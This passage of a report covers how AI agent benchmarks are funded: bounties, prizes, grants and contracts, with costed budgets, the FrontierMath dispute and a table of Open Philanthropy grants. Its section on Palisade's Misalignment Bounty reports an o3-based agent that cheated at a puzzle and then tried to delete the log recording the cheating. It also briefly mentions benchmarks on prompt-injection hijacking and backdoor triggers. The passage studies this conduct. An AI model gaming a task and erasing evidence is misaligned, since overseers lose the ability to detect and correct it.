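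METR paid out more than $100,000. At the base rate, that amount buys about 333 hours of tasks, or 33 tasks of ten hours each. METR stopped taking new submissions by 18 November 2024, and in *Pausing the Bounty* it invited people who still wanted to build tasks to do so as contractors. The notice gives no reason. METR may have had enough tasks, but the switch would also make sense if the main burden was checking strangers' work, because a contractor learns the standard once and applies it to every task. The bounty was also a way to find such people, and METR told contributors that it might fast-track the good ones through its hiring process.

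The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its own bounty in the same month, with guidance from METR. It wanted tests of dangerous abilities in autonomous agents, such as copying themselves across the internet, and it also offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved agents' performance. In the first stage, applicants submitted only a design. AISI extended the deadline of 30 November 2024 by two weeks because interest was higher than expected. Applicants with approved test designs then received £2,000 for computing and had until 15 March 2025 at the latest to build the tests.

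AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional ones. This implies 30 to 75 hours of work per task, if the low rate goes with the low total and the high rate with the high one. Xu and colleagues spent about 17 hours per task on TheAgentCompany, so AISI was allowing for harder tasks or more thorough testing. AISI's formula is closer than METR's to paying for effort, since a task that took longer to build could earn more. But AISI decided how long a task should have taken, and paid only for work that met its criteria.

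Submissions also had to meet the *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), which required builders to use Inspect and fully automate the scoring. Builders had to show that a person or a leading model could complete at least one version of the test, a lower bar than METR's full run by an outsider. They also had to include a unique string of characters so that AISI could later detect whether a model had trained on the files. The standard recommended, but did not require, consulting an expert in the field and making the test hard enough to last 12 to 24 months before saturation.

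Under the standard, AISI would also maintain any evaluation it accepted, so Black and colleagues required a file of notes for future maintainers. They also wanted builders to fix the exact version of all software and to replace live websites with static copies where possible. Neither of Open Philanthropy's calls has an equivalent provision. AISI does not appear to have published how many tasks it accepted or what it paid for them, so its terms show what it thought a good task was worth but not whether that price attracted good ones.

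### The cost of checking submissions

The Misalignment Bounty is better documented. Palisade ran it for five weeks in August and September 2025 to collect examples of agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards totalling $3,750 (one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250).

Each entrant submitted a prompt and a sealed environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in each one, used a language model to pick out genuine misbehaviour from the logs, and had people analyse the examples and choose the winners. In the top entry, the agent had to solve a puzzle without writing any code. It wrote a program to generate all 255 moves. The game detected the cheating and recorded it in a file, which the agent then tried to delete.

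The prizes were small because Palisade was buying examples, not a benchmark. The judges looked for novelty and "viral potential", and entrants could adjust a scenario repeatedly until it produced the behaviour they wanted. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding misbehaviour that nobody prompted. The collection shows that agents can behave in these ways, but the share of winning entries can't be used to estimate how often they do.

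Checking submissions can also cost more than the awards. If a person had spent half an hour on each of the 295 submissions at $50 an hour, checking would have cost nearly $7,400, about twice the prize money. Palisade's automated screening presumably kept the real cost lower, though building it also took work.

This problem is growing because language models make submissions easy to produce. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, are closing a bounty that paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop* describes a flood of AI-written reports, most of them nonsensical, which the maintainers had to read. Banning the senders did not stop it. A bounty for benchmark tasks would be an attractive target too, because the AI-written tasks in STAGE-Claw cost $35 to $40 each, and a person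 could submit dozens to a buyer paying £3,000 for each one accepted. If the buyer asked for a design first, a reviewer could reject such entries in minutes without running them, though people could still send them.

### Prizes for building a benchmark

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, ran SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, with money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The center's *$250K in Prizes* announced three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The competition opened in March 2024 and closed in February 2025. By default, entrants had to publish their code and data. They could submit an existing paper as long as they had released the benchmark after the opening date.

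The Center for AI Safety's benchmark competition drew nearly 100 submissions, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the April 2025 newsletter in which the Center announced the winners. Four judges from universities, philanthropy and the Center considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to measure. The first prizes went to Cybench, on hacking; AgentDojo, on whether outsiders can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the data it reads; and BackdoorLLM, on hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

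At least two of the winners had other funding. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) and *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which won a second prize for its tests of attacks on web applications, both acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy. AgentDojo was well known before it won. Its developers at the security company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich had released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The competition may have encouraged some teams to start or finish a benchmark, but we cannot tell from the list of winners how many would have done so anyway.

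The amounts also suggest that the prizes rewarded finished work rather than funding it. The $250,000 pool averaged about $2,500 for each of the roughly 100 entries. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours to set up and reproduce each of their 40 attacks, or 200 to 960 hours in total, excluding work on the shared framework and the experiments. Their $20,000 prize comes to between $21 and $100 an hour for that part of the work, but the average $2,500 would have paid only $2.60 to $12.50 an hour. Few teams could start on those terms without a salary from another source.

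Entrants also depend on the sponsor's finances. In an earlier competition, the Center for AI Safety offered prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 for benchmark ideas, with at least $100,000 in total. Submissions were to stay open until August 2023. The money came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A commenter on the announcement later reported that the organisers had cancelled the competition, probably because they had lost the funding. Anyone who had already started work had no claim to payment. A grantee who had already received the money would have been in a better position, though administrators of a bankrupt donor can try to recover its gifts.

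Another commenter thought prizes that large might attract people whom a grant-maker would never think to approach, because earlier AI safety competitions had offered less and drawn little work from outside the field.

### Paying for questions that models get wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions rather than an agent benchmark, but it is a clear example of how a reward can affect the quality of a test. The Center for AI Safety built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers and sponsored the prizes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 pool that paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. The pool averages $200 for each of the 2,500 published questions, though most of them earned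 their authors no money.

Entrants first put their questions through an automatic filter, which passed a question on only if several leading models failed it. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which reached human reviewers with graduate degrees. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* made the organisers the judges, with no appeal, and required entrants to confirm that they owned the copyright in their questions.

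The filter keeps questions that models fail, whether because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. If, hypothetically, 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and models never gave that answer, all 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. A small error rate among submissions can therefore become a large one after filtering, unless reviewers catch the errors.

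FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged that the published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that stump the models. The exam's organisers then reviewed a similar group of questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Reviewers can disagree about a correct answer, so neither figure is a pure error rate, but even the lower one is a serious problem for a test on which the leading models now score above 70%. The two organisations have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions.

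This is the effect that Holmström and Milgrom described. The organisers paid entrants for difficulty, which was easy to measure, but correctness was hard to measure and depended on the entrants' care. A better scheme would put more of the money into checking. The organisers could have split the same $500,000 evenly, offering $100 for each accepted question and spending $100 on an independent expert's time to check it. Fewer people might have entered, but the organisers received far more questions than they kept.

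### Prizes for beating a benchmark

Some prizes go to the people who do best on a benchmark rather than those who build it. These prizes pay for better AI systems, which Open Philanthropy's funding calls deliberately excluded, and they affect the benchmark itself differently.

The ARC Prize, which the entrepreneur Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet launched in 2024, offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of a hidden set of visual puzzles. Entrants had to work within a computing limit and publish their code to win a prize. The best score in 2024 was 55.5%, so nobody won the main award. The top team kept its method private and gave up its claim to the smaller prizes, so first place went to a team with 53.5%. In 2025 the organisers moved to a harder set of puzzles.

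The K Prize is closer to a test of agents. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, promised $1 million for an openly available model that could fix more than 90% of a set of real software faults. The organisers collected the faults after entries closed, to prevent contamination. The winner of the first round, which ended in July 2025, solved 7.5% and received $50,000. At the time, the best systems solved about 75% of SWE-bench Verified, a fixed public test of the same skill. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but K Prize entrants also had to use open models and limited computing.

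DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' systems competed to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per team, which covered part of the teams' costs. Each task cost the teams about $152 on average.

Prize contests give organisers a strong reason to maintain a benchmark, because contestants will look for any weakness in it and the test has to stay secret, fair and current. The prize money goes to the contestants, however, so organisers have to pay for each new round in some other way. A contest also lasts only as long as its sponsor stays interested, and a winning method may be so specialised that it reveals little about other systems.

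### The price of forty tasks

At AISI's rates, 40 tasks would cost £120,000 to £600,000, or roughly $150,000 to $760,000 at the exchange rate of late 2024. A grant under Open Philanthropy's first call was worth $0.3 million to $3 million. The bounty looks cheaper, but the two prices cover different things:

| | 40 tasks by bounty | One grant |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and programming the tasks | Included | Included |
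| Computing during development | £2,000 extra per approved builder | Included |
| Shared environment | Not included | Included, if the benchmark needs one |
| Review of submissions | Not included; the buyer's staff do it | Included within the team, but no outside review |
| Human baselines | Not included, apart from any test run | Included only if the team budgets for them |
| First results from agents | A trial run for each task | Required for the whole benchmark |
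| Upkeep | Not included; the buyer takes it on | Not included after the grant ends |

Including the missing items can change the comparison. Suppose, again with invented quantities, that 60 builders reach the second stage and AISI ends up with 40 good tasks. The builders' computing awards come to £120,000. Reviewing 200 designs for an hour each and 60 finished tasks for ten hours each takes 800 hours. Building a simulated company network for all the tasks takes another 1,000 hours, and having three experts spend eight hours each on every one of the 40 tasks takes 960. At £100 an hour, those 2,760 hours cost £276,000. The total is then £516,000 to £996,000, or about $0.65 million to $1.3 million, well within the range of the grants.

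Two real projects suggest that these assumptions are not excessive. The 3,000 hours spent on TheAgentCompany would have cost £300,000 to £600,000 at AISI's hourly rates. Baselines can also cost more than tasks. METR's 2025 study cost more than $150,000, compared with the roughly $100,000 METR had reported paying out in bounties.

A bounty is cheaper when the buyer already has the software and staff to run it. AISI had its own evaluation software, a template for submissions and technical staff to review them, so each extra task cost it little more than the bounty payment. A foundation with a few grant-makers and no engineers would have to hire people to do this work or pay someone else to run the bounty.

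### Which instrument suits which work

A two-stage bounty is a good way to buy single tasks if the buyer can specify the format exactly and test the result. The buyer can reject a bad task without affecting the rest, and can find specialists it has never heard of. Bounties also help keep tasks secret. METR told builders to keep their tasks off the public web, and AISI put accepted evaluations into a private collection. Dozens of builders still each know one of the tasks, but a leak by any one of them would expose only a small part of the set.

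A whole benchmark is better suited to a grant. Someone has to decide what the score should mean, build the environment, and choose tasks that cover the subject without all depending on the same skill. Someone paid by the task has little reason to do this, since the benefits go mainly to the other builders. The work takes months, and few academics can do it unpaid. The most valuable qualities of a benchmark are also hard to write into acceptance criteria, so a funder that gives a grant accepts the risk of a poor result. The funder can combine the two approaches by giving a grant to a team that designs the benchmark and buys some of the tasks through a bounty.

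Prizes work best alongside other funding. They can bring attention to good benchmarks, as SafeBench did, or turn up surprising examples from strangers, as Palisade's competition did. They are a poor way to fund a specific benchmark on a set schedule, because the funder cannot know who will enter and most entrants will need another income.

Contracts suit continuing service. Nobody can list next year's faults in advance, so a funder cannot set a price for each one or ask applicants to describe them in a proposal. Under a contract, the funder can pay for a period of availability, set deadlines for fixing a broken environment or testing a new model, and decline to renew if the work is poor. AISI already buys work this way. It has a £5 million research and evaluations contract with Rethink Priorities, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*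 (2025). It has also paid for work on the Inspect Evals collection under contract, according to the project's funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

A contract also needs a buyer who will notice when the service stops. AISI uses its evaluations to test new models, so a broken evaluation disrupts its own work. A foundation that pays for a public benchmark does not usually run it, and may hear about a fault long after the users do, if at all. It could make up for this by paying one of the benchmark's institutional users to manage the contract.

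## Selecting applicants, setting budgets and writing grant terms

A funder that pays in advance has most of its influence before it signs the agreement. Open Philanthropy used that time to choose applicants and settle their budgets, and any funder can also use it to agree with applicants on what will happen to the benchmark later.

### The application

Both of Open Philanthropy's calls began with an expression of interest, a short form outlining the project. In 2025 Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants who already had a plan spend no more than an hour on the form, and it aimed to reply within three weeks. It then asked successful applicants for a full proposal, which it expected to take two to six hours, and aimed to decide within another three weeks whether to investigate. A team that sent the form on the closing date, 1 April 2025, and took a week over the proposal could expect to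 hear by about 20 May whether Open Philanthropy would investigate.

During the investigation, a grant-maker discussed the project with the applicants, who could still change it. The two sides also finalised the budget then, so it was the natural time to discuss upkeep or make sure a team known for building agents would spend the money on measurement.

The short form saves a lot of work. Suppose 200 teams each spend an hour on the form, and the funder asks 40 of them for a proposal that takes four hours. The teams spend 360 hours, compared with 800 if all of them had to write the proposal. But Open Philanthropy did not plan to give feedback on most first forms, so a rejected team would usually not learn whether the problem was the idea or how they described it.

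In 2023 Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. In 2025 it widened the range to $200,000 to $5 million. The lower minimum suits the small jobs that the 2025 call added, such as converting an existing benchmark to Inspect. The higher maximum suits tasks that take leading experts several days.

### What reviewers can check before paying

A prototype of three or four finished tasks is better evidence than a description of forty. Reviewers can try the tasks, read the logs of an agent's attempts and test the grader. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, comes with a scripted solver that passes every task and runs without a paid model. With a script like this, a reviewer can confirm in minutes that a correct solution scores 100%. Reviewers can also check that a script that does nothing scores zero, which would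 have caught the fault in τ-bench's airline tasks.

Reviewers can also ask which experts have agreed to take part, for how many hours and at what rate. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy training environments for AI models, which have the same parts as agent benchmarks. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. The plan for supervising the experts therefore deserves more attention than the list of names.

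A plan for human baselines should say who will attempt the tasks, how long they will have, and whether they may use AI. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people other than the task's authors attempted each task. They had a flexible limit of four hours, were graded in the same way as the agents, and could use Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Many engineers now work this way, but the result compares an agent with a person helped by an agent.

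How people are paid can also affect the results. METR found that its payment scheme, which included bonuses for success, encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that when METR measured these people with the method it uses for AI agents, it got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, which it considered artificially low.

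It is impossible to know in advance how much work a benchmark will take. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for testing automatic graders, a contractor estimated that recording and reviewing 850 examples of computer use would take 1,960 hours. The job took 6,077.5 hours, 3.1 times the estimate, partly because calibrating the reviewers' judgements required extra rounds of checking. Recording alone took 3,400 hours, more than the estimate for the whole job.

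A prototype also cannot show how many of the later tasks will be usable. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns records of people programming with AI into benchmark tasks. Of 338 promising candidates, 242 passed all the checks. At that rate, a team that needs 40 tasks has to start with 56 promising candidates. Reviewers also cannot tell how soon models will saturate the benchmark, or whether anyone will use it.

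### A sample budget for forty tasks

A university team might spend nine months building a benchmark of 40 office tasks, set in a simulated company with three internal websites. Each task takes an expert four hours on average.

The largest cost is writing the tasks. Published figures for hours of labour per task vary widely, mainly because the tasks differ. *AgentSynth* (2025) calculates about 4.4 hours per task for OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use with tasks of at most 15 steps. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of long web searches, took at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks and their graders, or at least 7.7 hours per task. TheAgentCompany took 17 hours per task. For FrontierCode, a test of software engineering, the maintainers of the software projects spent more than 40 hours per task, according to *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*. The budget uses 40 hours per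 task because the sample tasks are long.

The hourly rate comes from METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for people to attempt its tasks, which offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a simple replica of a website and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. The project lead's salary comes from a comment on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The commenter had found an advertisement by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, for someone to lead work on a mathematics benchmark at $200,000 a year.

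*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests models on long tasks carried out by typing commands. The models averaged 94 minutes and $48.40 in usage fees per task.

| Item | Published figure | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | $200,000 a year | Nine months | $150,000 |
| Task writing | Over 40 hours per task | 40 hours per task at $100 an hour | $160,000 |
| Simulated websites | About $20,000 each | Three simple websites | $60,000 |
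| Engineering | $100 an hour | 500 hours to connect and reset the websites and program the graders; METR's rate applies | $50,000 |
| Outside checks | $100 an hour | Ten hours per task at the same rate | $40,000 |
| Human baselines | $100 an hour plus bonuses | Four attempts per task, four hours each, average bonus of $50 an hour | $96,000 |
| Trial runs of agents | $48.40 per attempt | Ten attempts per task | $19,000 |
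| First published results | $48.40 per attempt | Six models, five attempts each per task | $58,000 |
| Subtotal | | | $633,000 |
| Overheads | 30%, in a commenter's estimate for FrontierMath | The same share | $190,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$823,000** |

The total falls between the two university grants that drew complaints in 2024, which were for about $0.5 million and $1 million.

The budget allows four human attempts per task because many will fail. On METR's longer tasks, people often succeeded less than half the time. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, four attempts will produce two successes on average, but about one task in 16 will have none. The team would then have to estimate completion times for two or three of the 40 tasks, as METR did for tasks that nobody completed. Some teams avoid the cost of a controlled baseline by not running one. *The Hard Part Comes After Search*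 (2026), which tests how well agents gather information and present it in documents, has none. It estimates that one human attempt at each of its 110 tasks would take 330 hours and cost $4,950 at $15 an hour. At METR's basic rate, the same hours would cost $33,000.

Model usage is the hardest budget item to predict. The *CFAgentBench* team estimated that running Claude Opus 4.8 five times on each of its 40 short tasks would cost about $57. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, one run through 77 tasks cost about $30,581 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, and $285 with the cheapest. At GPT-6 Astra's cost per task, five attempts at each of the 40 sample tasks would cost about $79,000, more than the allowance for all six models. Such costs may lead even a well-funded project to leave out the models that matter most. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports skipping Claude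 Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because the run would have cost about $20,000.

Long attempts are expensive because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model at every step, and the history keeps growing. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending but only 21% of the solved tasks. Stopping after two hours would halve the bill, but it would also remove the successes that took longest, which matter most to a funder interested in long tasks.

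Automation could reduce the cost of writing tasks. The pipeline that used programming records took 1.77 hours of automated processing per finished task, but it depends on a supply of recorded work, and few professions have records as complete as programmers' logs. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested AI agents as task writers, and they spent between $4.81 and $27.69 in model fees per usable task. If agents could write the 40 sample tasks at $27.69 each, the writing would cost about $1,100 instead of $160,000, and the whole budget would fall from $823,000 to about $617,000. The project would still need its websites, baselines, checks and a lead.

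Underestimating the work leads to larger errors. If writing and checking the tasks took 3.1 times as long as planned, as it did for *AgentHorizon*, the total would rise to about $1.37 million. A grant-maker who approves $823,000 should therefore agree with the team in advance on what to cut if the work overruns. Otherwise, the team is likely to cut whatever comes last, such as baselines, documentation or outside checks.

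### Public and private tasks

The grant agreement should specify which tasks the team will publish. Publishing tasks makes them more likely to end up in models' training data, but keeping them private makes outsiders depend on whoever holds them. METR shares only a small subset of its main set of tasks, on request, to keep the rest out of training data.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call asked for both public and private tasks and a comparison of the scores. The comparison works poorly on a small benchmark. Suppose the sample team keeps ten of its 40 pass-or-fail tasks private, and a model's true success rate is 50%. With one attempt per task, the difference between the public and private scores has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so only a gap of at least about 36 points would be convincing evidence of contamination. Splitting the tasks evenly lowers that threshold to about 32 points.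 A funder that wants a useful comparison has to pay for more tasks.

The agreement also has to cover access to the private set. Testing a model through its developer's servers sends the developer the instructions and every file the agent opens, even if the answers stay hidden. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that some companies offer a service that doesn't keep this data. A grant could require the team to use such a service.

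Ownership matters because the tasks may be worth money. Barber and Denain found that AI laboratories pay $200 to $2,000 for a typical training task, and four to five times as much for exclusive rights. An employee at one supplier estimated that demand for training tasks was 10 to 20 times greater than demand for benchmarking tasks. Unless the agreement forbids it, a team that owns its private tasks could sell them to a developer for training, which would ruin them as a test.

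### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute arose over FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, because contributors learned the terms late. OpenAI paid for the problems under a commission, but a grant for an agent benchmark raises the same questions about terms.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that, after approaching several potential funders, it had agreed to produce 300 problems for OpenAI. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for this before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model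 with a score of 25% on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath paper first mentioned OpenAI's support in its fifth version, published that day.

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. They signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to send problems by email, but many did not know that an AI company could read their work. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made this complaint public. One commenter thought some contributors had probably believed they were helping to build a warning sign for dangerous AI.

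Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had specifically prevented the organisation from naming the funder or describing OpenAI's access, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that a laboratory was paying, without saying which one. It later conceded that the contract had allowed it to tell all of them this. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they take part.

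Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Some commenters wanted the promise in writing. One of the contributors doubted that this would help, since nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI had kept it, but another commenter answered that breaking a written promise would carry more legal risk. Others thought the main danger was one that a training ban would not prevent, because a company that holds the problems and answers can test dozens of small experimental models on them and keep whichever design changes raise the score. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. A grant agreement can address training on the problems and using them to choose model designs in separate terms.

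The held-out set lets outsiders check a reported score. Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the statements but not the solutions. Those problems were not ready when OpenAI reported its 25% score, and the lead mathematician at Epoch AI said the organisation could not vouch for the score until they were.

A similar arrangement covered a later, harder group of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI tests models on, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-out problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had access to (11%). The result gives no sign that access helped, although eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

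Epoch AI has since changed its terms. *About FrontierMath* describes a newer set of unsolved problems, released in July 2026, which Epoch AI alone owns. Anyone can buy the programs that check the answers, and the income helps to pay the mathematicians. OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch. On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI now lists the work it has done for OpenAI and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access. The list covers donations of $70,000 or more and may omit commissions worth less than $30,000. Access to a benchmark's private answers matters more than the size of a payment, so a funder could require the team to disclose anyone who has seen them, whatever they paid.

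### Responsibility and money after the end date

A university project can lose its maintainer when a student graduates or a researcher changes jobs. The grant agreement can specify who will handle fault reports after the grant ends, how quickly they should respond, and who takes over if they leave. It can also require the team to deposit the private tasks and server passwords with a second organisation. These promises are hard to enforce once the funder has paid the last instalment, so the funder needs to tie money to them.

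FrontierMath had an organisation to maintain it and sponsors willing to pay again. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI $70,000 to improve the benchmark in March 2025, four months after its release, and OpenAI paid for an audit of the data in 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across the whole benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These made up 42% of the original problems, even though expert mathematicians had vetted them. A team that had spent its grant and moved on to other work might never have found the errors.

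A funder can hold back part of the grant for upkeep and set the end date a year or two after the release. It could pay this reserve in stages, for example after the team fixes reported faults or publishes results for a new model. A reserve of 10% of the sample budget would be about $82,000. At the average price per attempt, testing one new model five times on each of the 40 tasks costs about $9,700, so the reserve would cover eight models and no repairs. It would cover only one model as expensive as GPT-6 Astra.

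## What Open Philanthropy's grants built

When Open Philanthropy closed its 2023 call on 26 July 2024, it put the total at $25 million. Public records of 23 grants under the call add up to $22,466,845. Some of these records are on Open Philanthropy's site and others are on the site of Good Ventures. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

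A typical record, Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, lists the grant amount, the month, the lead researcher and a sentence on the purpose. None of the 23 records includes the name of the finished benchmark. Linking a grant to a benchmark therefore requires a second source, usually the acknowledgements in the benchmark's paper.

### Who received the money

The table groups the grants by subject. It names a benchmark only if the funder, the recipient or the benchmark's paper links it to a grant. A dash means the award date is unconfirmed.

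| Recipient (lead) | Subject | Sum | Awarded | Benchmark and present state | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | Hacking | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Cybench, public | Good Ventures |
| New York University (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | Hacking | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | Hacking | $1,721,079 | – | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
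| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking | $800,000 | January 2024 | CVE-Bench, public | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli (Paul Bricman) | Hacking | $400,000 | – | None confirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang, second grant | Hacking | $265,000 | April 2025 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
| FutureHouse | Biology | $2,946,250 | – | LAB-Bench, public, with a successor | Open Philanthropy |
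| Center for Open Science | Scientific research | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | ReplicatorBench, released; a second in development | Good Ventures |
| Friedrich Schiller University Jena (Kevin Jablonka) | Chemistry | $828,979 | October 2024 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
| University of Oxford (Jakob Foerster) | Replicating computational papers | $622,167 | September 2024 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
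| Algorithmic Research Group | AI research | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | AI research ideas | $880,000 | – | None confirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research | $863,143 | – | None confirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | AI research | $756,396 | – | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
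| Matthew Kenney | AI research | $397,350 | – | None confirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| ETH Zürich (Florian Tramèr) | Attacks on AI defences | $130,000 | September 2024 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
| UC Berkeley (Koushik Sen) | Software engineering | $739,866 | – | None confirmed | Open Philanthropy |
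| Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | Office work | $547,452 | March 2024 | TheAgentCompany, public | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi and others) | Data science | $517,693 | July 2024 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
| FutureSearch | Forecasting | $606,600 | March 2024 | None confirmed | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus | Forecasting | $532,400 | – | Tournaments rather than a benchmark | Open Philanthropy |
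| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting | $100,000 | – | ForecastBench (probable), with a public leaderboard | Open Philanthropy |

About $2.5 million of the announced $25 million is missing from these records. The gap may be larger, because five of the grants, worth $2.9 million in total, have award dates after the call closed. If the $25 million covered only awards made by then, about $5.4 million is missing. Open Philanthropy may instead have counted grants it had approved but not yet recorded.

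At least one recipient is missing. In *Alexandru Marcoci awarded funding* (2024), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge announced an award under the call but did not give the sum. Marcoci and two colleagues planned hackathons in which language models, people and mixed teams would check whether social-science findings reproduce. One of those colleagues, Abel Brodeur, leads what appears to be the same project's work at the University of Ottawa, for which Open Philanthropy recorded $174,112 under its separate call for studies of wider effects.

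Other grants are also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy's page on Hashimoto's grant does not mention the call, but a copy of the record in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* does. Good Ventures lists another $680,000 for Kang to study AI benchmarks themselves, under a call on AI governance. Open Philanthropy's total spending on benchmarks therefore depends on which calls one includes.

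| Subject | Grants | Sum | Share of traced money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | $8.20 million | 36.5% |
| Biology, chemistry and other sciences | 4 | $6.10 million | 27.1% |
| AI research | 6 | $4.08 million | 18.2% |
| Software, office work and data science | 4 | $2.85 million | 12.7% |
| Forecasting | 3 | $1.24 million | 5.5% |

Benchmarks on hacking and various kinds of research received 82% of the money. The first question in the call for proposals was whether agents could replace people in professions that employ a large share of workers, yet only Carnegie Mellon's grant, 2.4% of the total, covers managers and accountants. No record mentions law, medicine, teaching or sales. Open Philanthropy may have received few good proposals on those subjects. It may also have cared more about the dangers it listed, since hacking is relevant to the theft of billions of dollars, and AI research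 to whether agents could speed up AI progress.

Open Philanthropy funded five teams to build hacking tests, which may have duplicated work but made a useful benchmark more likely. If each team had an even chance of producing one, independent of the others, the probability that at least one would succeed was about 97%.

The median grant was about $756,000. Three were below the advertised minimum of $300,000, including the Forecasting Research Institute's $100,000 and Kang's second grant. The five largest grants made up just over half the money. Two of those five, to New York University and the University of Maryland, totalled $3.8 million, and no benchmark has been confirmed from either.

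### How certain the links are

Six benchmarks have at least a probable link to a grant under the call, and the matching grants total about $9.0 million, or 40% of the traced money. The other 60% was not necessarily wasted, since teams may have published under names that the record does not suggest, may have kept their tasks private, or may still be working.

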